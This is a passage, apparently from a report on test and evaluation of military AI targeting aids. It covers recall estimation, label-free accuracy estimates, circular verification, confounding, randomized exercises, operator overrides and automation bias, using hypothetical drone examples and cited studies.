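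If those patients were typical of their groups, about 67 of the 100 and 50 of the 400 had cancer, so sensitivity was only about 57 per cent. But this correction depends on five missed cancers, each counted as ten. If the biopsies had found two instead of five, the estimate would have been 77 per cent. Statistical corrections are therefore unreliable when the checks find only a few misses, which is likely when a unit checks a few frames of empty-looking woodland.

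Wildlife biologists estimate how many animals they missed by comparing two observers, and analysts could do the same for the drone. Suppose the model finds 300 real vehicles, after analysts have removed its false marks. An independent review finds 200, of which 120 are also among the model's 300. The model therefore found 120 of the review's 200, or 60 per cent. If it found all other vehicles equally well, its 300 are 60 per cent of the total:

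300 × 200 ÷ 120 = 500 vehicles

Together the two found 380 different vehicles, so both missed about 120 of the estimated 500. The analyst has to match the two lists carefully. If position errors hid 20 of the 120 matches between the lists, the estimated total would rise to 600 and the estimated recall would fall to 50 per cent.

The method also assumes that the vehicles found by the review are no easier for the model to find than the rest. Camouflage breaks this assumption. Suppose the area also contained 250 vehicles under nets that hid them from both the model and the reviewers. The counts of 300, 200 and 120 would not change, so the estimated recall would still be 60 per cent. But the true total would be 750 and the true recall 40 per cent. When the same vehicles are hard for both the model and the reviewers to find, the estimated recall tends to be too high.

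In *Practical Bias Correction in Aerial Surveys of Large Mammals*, Lubow and Ransom (2016) tested a refined version of the method on wild horse herds of known size in the American West. Observers in the front and back seats of an aircraft searched without seeing or hearing one another, and the analysis adjusted for conditions such as distance and vegetation. All six estimates came within about 14 per cent of the true number, including one from a survey in which the observers missed roughly half the horses.

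Most of that country was open and flat. In earlier work under more varied conditions, relying on two sightings alone would have given totals up to 22.7 per cent too low. An error of that size would make a true recall of 46 per cent look like 60 per cent. Uneven visibility does not always cause such large errors. *Effects of distance on detectability of Arctic waterfowl using double‐observer sampling* found that allowing for distance hardly changed its totals. The helicopter's floats blocked the view of nearby birds for the rear observer, who seems to have compensated by concentrating on birds further away.

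The survey in which Lubow and Ransom's method failed is the most relevant to war. In one part of Nevada, the horses ran from the helicopter, some of them probably into areas that the observers had already covered. The researchers estimated that 509 horses had disappeared between two surveys, but managers had removed 467, a number outside the estimate's 95 per cent interval. Enemy crews who hear a drone and drive under the trees could cause the same kind of error. Lubow and Ransom warn that the survey data cannot show whether the correction has worked, so the result has to be compared with a known total.

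The choice of second observer matters at least as much as the formula. A person who reviews the drone's own video will find some of the model's misses, but the same mist, angle and nets that hinder the model also hinder the reviewer. In *Deep in the Jungle* (2026), a study of chimpanzees in dense forest, a detector missed about 37 per cent of the sightings that a human annotator made, but neither could count a chimpanzee hidden from the camera. A radar on another aircraft, or a patrol that does not know where the drone looked, is closer to an independent observer.

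### Estimating accuracy without ground truth

Because ground truth is scarce, researchers have tried to estimate accuracy from a model's outputs alone. The simplest method is to average the confidence scores. If the scores can be read as probabilities, 1,000 marks with an average score of 0.8 should include about 800 correct ones. Engineers can calibrate the scores, which means adjusting them to match the success rates on labelled test data, but they may no longer match when conditions change.

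Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, tested ways to estimate error rates without ground truth, using a coastal radar in Yantai, China. They trained eight detectors, each on one recording of ships, buoys and waves, and applied each detector to 70 other recordings from the same three days. They then used the ground truth to compare the estimated error rates with the real ones. The average-confidence method was off by about 32 percentage points, averaged with equal weight on low, medium and high error rates. A method that counts the answers below a preset threshold was off by 27 points. Both methods were least accurate where the detectors had degraded most, because the detectors' confidence stayed high even when they made mistakes.

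Zang and colleagues propose a method that compares the mix of the model's answers with the mix of true classes in the training data. Suppose 10 per cent of the objects in the drone's training data were tanks, and the model now labels 40 per cent of objects as tanks. If the true share is still 10 per cent, at least 30 per cent of the model's answers must be wrong. The method's estimates of accuracy were off by only 2 to 4 percentage points, depending on the version.

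In a war, however, the share of tanks can change overnight. If an armoured brigade has arrived and 40 per cent of the objects are tanks, the method could give an error rate of 30 per cent for a model that had made no mistakes. Zang and colleagues state that they assume a stable mix, which was reasonable for one radar covering one stretch of sea.

Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) calibrate the scores separately for each class in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*. Models tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones, such as armoured vehicles in the drone's video, so applying the same correction to every class can make the figures for the rare class less accurate. Their tool also estimates precision and recall, and it reduced the estimation error by 43 per cent in real-world classification tasks. They concentrated on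 changes in how the images were made, such as hospitals setting up their scanners differently. For the drone, this would be more like a new camera than a new enemy tactic.

Many of these methods assume that the inputs may change but the relation between an input and the right answer stays the same, according to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026). An enemy can break this assumption. Suppose nine in ten objects with a certain appearance were tanks in the test data. The enemy then sets out inflatable decoys that look identical on camera, and now only half of such objects are tanks. Each image and score still looks like those in the test data, so an analyst with only this data cannot tell that the model has become less accurate.

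A second model can provide a check, since two models that give different labels to the same object cannot both be right. Agreement is much weaker evidence, because both models may make the same mistake. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the example of two models that judge false claims. One wrongly accepts 10 per cent of them and the other 5 per cent. If their errors are independent, both models accept the same 0.5 per cent of the claims. If the weaker model shares every error of the better one, that rises to 5 per cent, even though each model is as accurate as before.

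In tests of 15 language models, up to 37 per cent of claims that two models both accepted were false. Pairing models from different families made their errors less correlated but hardly reduced the number of false claims that both accepted. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on one set of questions and 60 per cent on another. More accurate models tended to share more of their errors. These results are for text, but image models trained on the same photographs may well make the same mistakes. A force that relies on agreement between models should first measure how often they fail together.

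Contradictions are stronger evidence of error than agreement is of correctness. Gorbett and colleagues give each model a claim and its opposite, and a model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. The drone's model might similarly label the same parked vehicle a tank on one pass and a truck on the next. Counting such cases gives a minimum number of errors without ground truth, but it misses consistent errors, such as calling a tractor a tank on every pass.

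Zang and colleagues intend their estimates to trigger updates to a detector. A military unit could also use them to decide when it is worth using a patrol or a satellite image to check what was really there.

### When the AI's answer becomes the evidence

Ground truth is supposed to be independent of the system, but analysts who have already seen the AI's answer may repeat it, a problem called circular verification. Suppose 700 of the drone's 1,000 marks are correct, and analysts review the video with the model's boxes and labels already drawn on it. They confirm 680 of the correct marks, but they also confirm 150 of the 300 errors, because a blurred shape looks more like a tank when it is labelled "tank". They report a precision of 83 per cent instead of 70.

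An operator's acceptance of a mark is even weaker evidence. The operator may have recognised the tank, or may have had no time to question the model. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics raised this concern at a hearing in Washington. If they are right, an analyst who counts accepted marks as correct is measuring how often operators go along with the model.

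This circularity can also span several organisations. Suppose a model marks a building as a headquarters, an analyst copies the label into the target file, and a strike destroys the building. The damage assessment then records a destroyed headquarters. Anyone who compares the model's log with the assessment will find that they agree, even though nobody had independent evidence of what the building was. If the label was wrong, engineers who train the next version on that record will teach it the same error.

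Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and interpret evidence in ways that support an existing belief, already affected targeting without AI. The New York Times found that American military documents on air strikes repeatedly pointed to it. RAND notes that someone who judged the risk to civilians low before approving a strike has little reason to spend time afterwards looking for evidence of harm.

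The reviewers who supply the true labels should record them before seeing the model's. They should receive the frames without the model's marks, with the frames it marked and those it did not mixed in random order. They also should not see the intelligence report that led the drone's crew to expect tanks. The unit can measure the effect of the marks by showing them to a randomly chosen half of the reviewers. If the model's precision is 83 per cent by that half's labels and 70 per cent by the other half's, the marks are influencing the reviewers.

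### Categories without an agreed answer

Reviewers who work independently may disagree about what they see. In *Using Deep Learning to Count Albatrosses from Space* (2019), eight people marked birds on the same satellite images. A deep learning model had a precision of 82 per cent and a recall of 80 per cent when measured against a reference observer. Its precision was low against the person who had marked the fewest birds, because it found many objects that this person had left out but most of the others had counted as albatrosses.

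Whether a person is a "combatant" depends on a definition as well as on facts. Suppose a model flags 100 people as combatants. Of these, 50 carry arms for an armed group, 20 drive or cook for it, and 30 have no connection with it. The model's precision is 50 per cent if only the armed members count as combatants, and 70 per cent if the drivers and cooks do too. More surveillance could not show which figure is right, because they differ only in the definition used.

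A reviewer who assumes that everyone at a target is a combatant unless evidence shows otherwise may even conclude that 100 per cent of the system's identifications were correct. After an American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, the Pentagon first concluded that the strike had killed Islamic State militants who were preparing an attack. The Express Tribune's *Study faults US military on civilian casualties* reported that the strike had in fact killed 10 civilians, seven of them children. If an AI model had chosen that target, analysts who relied on the first assessment would have recorded a correct identification.

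Any accuracy figure for a category such as "militant" depends on who counts as a member and on what the reviewers already believed. This includes the figure reported for Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people as suspected militants. Testers should write down the definition before the review begins and let reviewers answer "cannot tell", so that readers can see how many cases the evidence could not settle.

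## How can the AI's effect be separated from conditions, the enemy and the operator?

Suppose a unit knows how each of its drone missions ended and finds that they succeeded more often with the AI on than with it off. The AI may have caused the difference, but crews may also have used it mainly on the easier missions.

Measuring the AI's effect on a mission requires knowing what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe that, because each mission takes place only once. Analysts can only estimate an average effect by comparing missions that used the AI with missions that did not, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on how alike the two groups are in other respects.

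They also have to decide what "without the AI" means. A crew that has relied on the AI's marks for a year may search poorly on its first afternoon without them. A commander could compare that afternoon with an ordinary one to learn what to expect if the AI fails. But the same comparison would exaggerate the benefit of buying the system, because a crew that had never used the AI would have kept its searching skills.

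### What influences both the AI's use and the result

Confounding is the distortion that arises when something else influences both whether crews use the AI and how their missions turn out. For the drone, there are at least five likely causes:

| Factor | How it affects use of the AI | How it is related to the result | The AI will look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Crews switch the AI off in fog | Tanks are harder to find in fog | Too good |
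| Terrain | Staff send the drones with AI over open country | Vehicles are easier to see in the open | Too good |
| Enemy skill | Commanders save the AI for the hardest sectors | Skilled enemies hide better and shoot down more drones | Too bad |
| Unit quality | The best units receive the AI first | Good crews succeed more often anyway | Too good |
| The operator's decision | The operator switches the AI off when it makes obvious mistakes | The mission is already going badly | Too good |

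Several of these sources of error usually operate at once, so an analyst can't assume which direction the total error runs. Operators who switch the AI off during a mission create a particular problem, because this moves some of the model's worst missions into the "AI off" group. Analysts can prevent this by grouping missions by whether the AI was on at take-off.

### A better total and worse results

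The hypothetical unit flies 1,000 missions with the AI and 1,000 without it:

| Weather | AI on | AI off |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 640 of 800 succeed (80%) | 170 of 200 succeed (85%) |
| Fog | 60 of 200 succeed (30%) | 320 of 800 succeed (40%) |
| All missions | 700 of 1,000 succeed (70%) | 490 of 1,000 succeed (49%) |

Crews with the AI did 21 percentage points better overall, but worse in both clear weather and fog. The totals mostly compare clear weather with fog, because crews flew four-fifths of the missions with the AI in clear weather and four-fifths of the missions without it in fog. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

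To remove the effect of the weather, the analyst gives both groups the same mix. With equal numbers of clear and foggy missions, the success rate is the average of the two rates:

AI on: (80 + 30) ÷ 2 = 55 per cent

AI off: (85 + 40) ÷ 2 = 62.5 per cent

The mix should match the place where the force intends to use the system. In a region with nine clear days in ten, the rates would be 75 and 80.5 per cent, so the AI's disadvantage would shrink from 7.5 points to 5.5.

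### Comparing like with like

This calculation is the simplest remedy for confounding. It requires a record of the conditions on every mission and enough missions of each kind both with and without the AI. If crews never used the AI in fog, no calculation could show how it performs there. When there are many factors to consider, analysts can match individual missions or use a regression model, but these methods also adjust only for factors that somebody recorded.

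An unrecorded factor can reverse the answer again. Suppose the unit used the AI mostly against well-hidden enemies. The 1,000 clear-weather missions might then divide like this:

| Enemy, in clear weather | AI on | AI off |
|---|---|---|
| Poorly hidden | 190 of 200 succeed (95%) | 144 of 160 succeed (90%) |
| Well hidden | 450 of 600 succeed (75%) | 26 of 40 succeed (65%) |
| All clear-weather missions | 640 of 800 succeed (80%) | 170 of 200 succeed (85%) |

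The totals are the same as before, but now the AI does better against both kinds of enemy. An analyst who adjusted only for weather would have concluded that the AI did harm in clear conditions. Enemy skill is much harder to record than fog. Staff may rate an enemy as skilled because the mission failed, in which case the rating depends on the result.

Adjusting for too much causes a different error. If the AI lets crews fly higher, and the enemy shoots down fewer drones as a result, an analyst who compares only missions at the same altitude will miss part of the AI's benefit. The analyst should adjust for conditions that existed before the crew switched the AI on, but not for anything the AI could have changed.

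Groups given the same tasks can still differ in other ways. In the US Air Force's DASH 3 experiment in 2025, human planners typically took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48 per cent of their options were viable. The best AI tool reached 97 per cent, according to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. But the organisers deliberately gave the planners, most of whom knew air operations, unfamiliar problems and put them under stress, as Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) explains. The company behind the best tool had reformatted the briefing data so that its software could use them.

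The 97 per cent is also the best score among several tools. The best of several scores is usually partly due to luck, so this tool would probably score lower if the Air Force repeated the experiment. The result shows that one tool did very well with prepared data, but it can't show how much the tool would help experienced planners with familiar work.

### Random assignment in exercises

An exercise director can avoid most of these problems by randomly choosing, before each mission, whether the AI will be on. Fog, skilled enemies and good crews then tend to be spread evenly between missions with and without the AI, as do factors that nobody thought to record. If there are few missions, it helps to randomize separately for clear and foggy days. The result may not hold in war, and random assignment in combat raises ethical problems.

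The method fails if analysts later sort the missions by whether crews used the AI instead of by the draw. Suppose the AI has no effect. Crews fly 100 missions assigned to the AI and 100 assigned to work without it. In each group, 56 of the 70 clear missions and 9 of the 30 foggy ones succeed, for a total of 65. But the crews assigned to the AI switch it off in fog. Sorted by actual use, the missions have a success rate of 80 per cent with the AI and 57 per cent without it, so the AI seems to add 23 percentage points. Sorting by assignment correctly shows no difference. It measures the effect of giving crews the AI, including their freedom not to use it.

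Units also share information. If a crew with the AI finds a tank and radios its position to a crew without the AI, both benefit and the difference between them shrinks. To limit this, the director can assign the AI to whole battalions or whole days instead of single missions, but then has far fewer independent comparisons.

Even with single missions, it is hard to get a large enough sample. The unit would need about 670 missions with the AI and 670 without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the 7.5-point difference in the example. Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024) observe in *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* that testers of most systems can get tens of human participants at best.

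### The same crew with and without the AI

When crews are scarce, each can fly some missions with the AI and some without. This compares each crew with itself, so differences between good and bad units don't distort the result. The order has to be random, because crews learn the terrain and get tired, and the scenarios have to change, because crews will remember where they found the tanks.

An aid's effect is hard to separate from those of order and fatigue when all three vary together. A US Navy study, *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025), analysed 36 service members who searched sonar images for threats on the seabed during more than 24 hours awake. They worked once without automatic cues, while alert, and then three times with cues as they grew more tired. Their accuracy with the cues remained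 stable. The cues may have protected them from fatigue, but no one worked without cues while tired, so their accuracy might have been just as stable unaided. Their trust in the cues and their ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones did decline.

Crews may also carry habits from one condition into the other. In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified patterns of dark and light cells, and a simulated AI gave wrong advice on one type of pattern. In a second phase, people who had used the AI without a warning misclassified 24 per cent of the patterns of that type, compared with 15 per cent for those warned that the AI could err and 6 per cent for those who had never used the AI. A drone crew that learns the AI's mistakes in the morning may repeat them without it in the afternoon, which would make the AI look less harmful than it is. Some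 crews should therefore never use the AI during the trial.

### Staggered rollout

Armed forces rarely have enough new equipment for every unit at once. If they choose the order of delivery at random, they can compare units that have the AI with those still waiting, without holding back any equipment they could have issued.

Suppose brigade A receives the AI in October, and its success rate rises from 50 per cent in September to 65 per cent in November. Brigade B has not yet received the AI, but its rate rises from 50 to 60 per cent over the same period because the trees have lost their leaves. The AI's estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, 5 percentage points instead of 15. This assumes that the two brigades would have improved equally without the AI, which is easier to believe if many brigades take part and they receive the AI in random order.

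Commanders tend to give new equipment to their best units. If the best brigade succeeded in 60 per cent of missions before it received the AI and 66 per cent afterwards, while the others remained at 45 per cent, a simple comparison afterwards would put the AI's effect at 21 points. If nothing else changed, at most 6 of those points can be due to the AI. Giving the AI to units that are doing badly also distorts the comparison, because a unit that receives it after an unusually bad month will probably do better the next month anyway.

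The force should issue recorders to every unit before any unit receives the AI. If the recorders arrive with the AI, nobody will have comparable data on missions without the AI. Even with good records, the comparison may become harder to interpret over time. The enemy may learn to hide from the AI in one sector, then use the same methods against every unit that receives it later. The developers may also update the model halfway through the rollout.

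A crew may perform worst in its first month with the AI, because it has to learn a new screen while doing its usual work. Analysts should therefore group units by how long they have had the system. If the effect is minus 3 points in the first month and plus 6 in the fifth, an average over all units depends mainly on how many are new to the system.

### Shadow running and replay

In shadow running, which the US Navy tried with its Aegis twin, a model runs but nobody sees its outputs during the mission. This is possible even in combat, because the model's errors cannot affect the mission. If somebody establishes the ground truth, analysts can see what the model would have added to an unaided crew's work.

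Suppose an area contains 50 armoured vehicles. The crew finds 42, and the shadow model finds 40, including 6 that the crew missed. A crew that kept all its own finds and accepted those 6 would reach 48, while one that relied entirely on the model would find only 40, fewer than it found unaided. Shadow running cannot show where in this range a real crew would fall, because the crew never saw the model's marks.

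Replay means running a model on stored inputs after the mission. Two versions can process the same frames, so the weather, the terrain and the enemy's behaviour are identical. Replay takes few resources, and analysts can repeat it thousands of times. It requires the raw video and ground truth for the objects in it. It also requires recordings that the developers did not use to train either version, because a version trained on them would have an unfair advantage.

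Replay is much weaker evidence of what would have happened on the mission. In the earlier example, the old model marked a tractor as a tank, and the operator zoomed in for six seconds. If a new model had not marked the tractor, the camera would have stayed on the whole edge of the wood, where a real tank might have been crossing a gap. The recording doesn't show the gap during those six seconds, because the camera was zoomed in on the tractor.

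The operator then accepted the mark and the artillery fired. Enemy crews nearby may have driven away or switched off their engines when they heard the shells. With the new model, the artillery would not have fired, and those crews might have stayed where they were. The recording can't show what they would have done either. A replay is therefore most reliable up to the first moment when the two models would have led somebody to act differently. Shadow running has a similar limit, because the drone goes where the unaided crew steers it.

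Analysts can learn something about how operators would have reacted to the AI's marks by showing them the stored video, with the marks visible to a randomly chosen half of the operators. The operators still can't turn the camera, however. A simulator would let them turn it, but the simulated enemy would react only in ways the programmers expected.

### Reading an operator's overrides

An override is a decision by the operator to reject or change what the AI proposes. Suppose the drone's model makes 100 marks, of which 80 are correct:

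| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct marks | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Wrong marks | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

Of the 75 accepted marks, 70 are correct, so an analyst who checks only those will put the model's precision at 93 per cent instead of 80. If the force then removes the operator because the model seems so precise, the number of wrong marks acted on will rise from 5 to 20.

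By contrast, the 10 correct marks that the operator rejected make the model look less useful than it is, because the crew reports 70 tanks when the model found 80. Helmer and colleagues point out that many systems depend on a person to correct the machine's errors, but testers generally do not check whether people do so, and they often ignore the possibility that people will overrule correct answers.

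The share of marks that operators override is therefore a poor measure of the model. Another operator might also reject 25 of the 100 marks, but reject only correct ones. That operator would accept 55 correct and 20 wrong marks, a precision of 73 per cent instead of 93, although the model and override rate are the same.

Somebody also has to check the rejected marks to interpret overrides. An operator may reject a good mark because another unit is already firing at the tank or because civilians are nearby. Letting operators choose from a short list of reasons on the screen would separate those decisions from judgements that the model was wrong.

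Overrides are harder to judge when the AI controls a vehicle. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) describes a rating scale that a former military test pilot developed for AI systems on aircraft. Evaluators rate each intervention by the consequence it avoided and note whether the pilot followed an existing procedure or had to improvise. They must also decide whether the intervention was appropriate or reduced the safety margin, which often depends on what the AI would have done next. If the pilot took over two seconds before the AI would have turned away from a hill, the flight log will show only the pilot's turn. Running the AI in a simulator from the logged position can help show what it would have done, provided the simulator reproduces the aircraft and its sensors well enough.

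### Do operators rely on the AI too much?

Operators may rely too much on a machine's advice, which researchers call automation bias, or reject it without good reason, which they call algorithm aversion. Both are hard to recognise in field data because a log rarely shows what the operator would have decided alone. In an experiment, researchers can record the operator's own decision before showing the advice.

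In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Each cadet identified ten aircraft as friendly or enemy from features such as the shape of the tail. In most trials, the cadet then received advice attributed to an AI or a human analyst and could change the answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. In the easier trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for 702 members of the public of similar age and education. These percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When it was wrong, the adjusted estimates were about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public.

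Participants were not randomly assigned to the cadet and public groups. The cadets scored 77 per cent in the practice round and the public 52 per cent, and the public took the test three years before the cadets did. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but they acknowledge that they cannot prove military training made the difference.

They also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials, about as often as the public. They cite the shooting down of an airliner by USS Vincennes in 1988 as an example of how disastrous such rejections can be. But this figure probably exaggerates the cadets' distrust. It is a share of 516 trials, almost exactly the number of easier trials with AI advice that the cadets completed. The "rejections" therefore seem to include many cases in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had nothing to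 change.

Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when told that testing was still under way. The descriptions were randomly assigned, so the description itself caused the difference. In a field trial, two units with the same model could therefore perform differently because their briefings differed.

Experienced personnel may also be wary of an AI when lives are at stake. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), researchers built a replica of an AI system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike based on information from human intelligence officers than from the AI, especially when the expected collateral damage was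 high. According to Shereshevsky's account of the research in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), more detailed information removed the difference. The team found no evidence of automation bias. However, these results concern only willingness to approve strikes. Reluctance to follow the AI is a mistake only if its targets are at least as good as the officers'.

In an Australian experiment, AI labels made no detectable difference to officer cadets' decisions about whether to shoot. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, showed the cadets videos of a person who might be holding a weapon, with correct labels, incorrect labels or none. When the labels had no significant effect on 54 cadets, the researchers blurred the videos and tested 27 others, and again found no significant effect.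 But a test on so few people could easily miss a real effect. For one of the two blurred series, the published margin of error means that correct labels could have changed a 50 per cent chance of deciding correctly to anything from about 39 to 67 per cent. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, add that the cadets had been told the labels might be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them.

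Average accuracy can also stay the same when people rely heavily on advice. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026), 295 people judged online whether 80 faces were real or synthetic. They were given advice, supposedly from an AI or from other people, and half of it was wrong. They were right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent in an earlier study without advice. At 67 per cent accuracy, people who ignored the advice would agree with about 27 of the 40 correct pieces and 13 of the 40 wrong ones. Participants agreed with 30 and 17. The advice therefore seems to have changed several answers per person, but the improvements and the new errors cancelled out. With better advice, the same reliance would have raised accuracy.

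Other experiments found much more harm. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports that random AI feedback reduced accuracy by about 20 per cent in two sets of simulated decisions about whether to kill. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with advice from a supposed AI. When the advice was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones.

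The radiologists had first seen ten cases in which the advice was always right, while the Australian cadets had heard a warning. Such differences in what people know about the AI, and in how hard each task is without help, probably explain part of the disagreement between the experiments. Reliance also changes with use. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* cites research in which people trusted an AI less after seeing it make a mistake, even though it clearly outperformed humans. A drone operator may therefore follow the model too readily after a good month and reject correct marks after one embarrassing error.

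A force can measure how often its own operators over-rely on the model by secretly inserting marks it knows are wrong among the model's real ones during training, and it can repeat the measurement after several months of use. These studies do not give a general rate that it could apply to its operators instead.

### Judging the human and the AI together

If a person can accept, reject or act on the AI's outputs, an evaluation of how well missions go should assess the human and the AI together. Helmer and colleagues give the example of an AI that is 95 per cent reliable but whose errors are hard for people to correct. It may perform worse in use than one that is 90 per cent reliable and works better with its operators. Suppose operators catch one in five of the first AI's errors and four in five of the second's, and never overrule a correct answer. The first team is then right 96 per cent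 of the time and the second 98 per cent.

The AI may also change how people work with one another. The Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes NASA experiments with flight crews who used electronic checklists with automated cues. When the cues were wrong, these crews followed them more often than crews with paper checklists, and talked less before deciding. An analyst who scored the cues and the pilots separately would not have noticed that the crews talked less, though more discussion might have caught the error.

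Comparing three scores shows where a team's performance comes from: the crew alone, the crew with the AI, and an imaginary crew that always follows the AI. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) uses this comparison in medicine. The study simulated clinicians who always followed the AI, using decisions by unaided clinicians that happened to match the AI's advice. Suppose the drone's crew is right 70 per cent of the time alone and 76 per cent with the AI, but would be right 80 per cent of the time if it always followed the AI's advice. The AI helps, but the crew's overrides do more harm than good, so better training may improve results more than a better model would. If the crew scored 85 per cent with the AI, its overrides would be an important part of the system's performance.

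An evaluation can easily measure only the machine's part of the work. In DASH 2, an earlier experiment in the same US Air Force series, teams with software competed against teams without it in matching weapons to targets. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software was about as accurate as people and generated 30 times as many options. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 options per problem, with three minutes to choose among them. The number of options is little evidence of whether the crews chose better ones, and the published account gives no separate accuracy figure for the crews' final choices.

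The Department of Defense acknowledged in 2025 that its measures of how people and autonomous systems work together were "not yet comprehensive or mature". Its guidebook excludes decision aids that do not act physically, so it would not cover a program that only recommends targets.

Testing the model alone is still useful for choosing between two versions, finding faults or judging a function in which nobody can intervene, such as an attack drone's final approach after its radio link has failed. But a good score for the model does not guarantee a good score for the team, and a team's score applies only to similar operators with a similar workload. Suppose an operator in a trial watches one drone and has six seconds to check each mark. If the unit later gives that operator six drones, about one second remains for each mark, and the trial no longer predicts the team's performance, even though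 the model has not changed.

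## What can exercises show about performance in combat?

In an exercise, soldiers use an AI-enabled system with their own staff and radios against an opponent who tries to win. The organisers can still find out where every vehicle was, so exercise data are usually better than combat data for counting a model's errors. They are weaker evidence of how often those errors will occur in a war, because exercises omit or soften many of the conditions that cause them.

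### Known positions and real users

On an instrumented training area, vehicles carry position trackers, and lasers on the weapons register simulated hits. The trackers provide a list of the vehicles present, which a combat record lacks. Suppose they show that 25 of the opposing force's armoured vehicles passed under the hypothetical drone's camera and the model marked 15 of them. Its recall is 60 per cent, and nobody has to search the video for missed vehicles to calculate it. The analyst still has to decide what counts as a miss. If 5 of the 25 were inside barns, the model found 15 of the 20 visible vehicles, or 75 per cent. Both figures are useful, but a commander who wants to know how many armoured vehicles are in the valley needs the lower one, because it accounts for the hidden vehicles.

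An exercise can also be repeated. The director can send the same column down the same road the next morning with the AI off, or randomly choose which crews may use it. The users are soldiers with other work to do, a condition that developers' demonstrations seldom reproduce. The director can also let a mistake go uncorrected. If the model marks an ambulance as a rocket launcher, the staff can pass the mark through to a simulated strike, and the analyst learns whether anyone would have stopped it. In combat, anyone who noticed the error would have to intervene at once.

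### What the exercise changes

Safety rules keep drones in fixed corridors, away from helicopters and troops, and confine live fire to an impact area. An operator who knows that every target lies inside that area is unlikely to select a school as a target. Units also train in the same few areas year after year, so crews know where a tank can hide, and developers may have trained the model on images of the same terrain.

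The opposing force in an exercise usually acts to suit the training. If a battalion is there to practise defence, the opposing force has to attack, and its vehicles will cross open ground at about the time the staff expect. In an article carried by Air Force Times, Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because of camouflage. An opposing force with two days to set up and no fear of dying may not hide as well as troops in combat.

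Exercises restrict jamming because airliners, ambulances and mobile phones near the training area depend on the same radio frequencies and satellites. A drone therefore keeps its radio link and can determine its position for most of the exercise, so its log will be more complete than one from a war.

Few civilians enter a training area, so the data contain few of the tractors, buses and families that the model could mistake for targets. This raises the model's precision, as on a range full of parked tanks, and leaves the worst errors almost untested. If ten role-players act as civilians and the model mistakes none of them for fighters, its true error rate for such people could still be as high as 26 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level.

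Companies often send engineers to help during exercises, and a system that works with their help may not work without it. The exercise is also meant to train the unit, so nobody will stop to record why an operator rejected a mark when the battalion is losing its mock battle. The U.S. Army's *Dirty Data* attributes inaccurate manual entries across the service to high tempo, competing requirements and a habit of ticking boxes, and argues that stricter reporting rules have increased compliance without increasing accuracy. Automatic logging is therefore safer in an exercise.

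Most of these distortions make the AI look better than it would in a war, but some make it look worse. A safety corridor may keep the drone too high for its camera to see clearly, and soldiers who first saw the software two days earlier will use it badly.

### Scarlet Dragon: 20 people instead of 2,000

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys to crises at short notice, runs the best-known exercises with military AI. Its Scarlet Dragon series began in 2020 as a tabletop exercise and now takes place three times a year, according to the Department of War. The corps used the series to develop the Maven Smart System, which applies computer vision to satellite and drone images and passes possible targets through the chain of command.

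In the exercises that *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes, soldiers practise the whole targeting sequence: they find possible targets, identify and locate them, filter out those they may not lawfully attack, rank the rest, assign them to firing units and fire. Each round of exercises starts with simple simulations and ends with live fire against practice targets. Developers change the software in 90-day cycles timed to the exercises, so the version that produced a given result may no longer be in use three months later.

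Her paper, published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is also the first source of the most quoted result. She writes that the corps matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war with roughly 20 people, whereas the earlier cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". This comparison of workload depends on the two cells having performed equally well, but Probasco does not say which measure of performance they matched, who counted the staff or how, and she gives no reference. She wrote the paper in collaboration with the corps, which supplied data and interviews.

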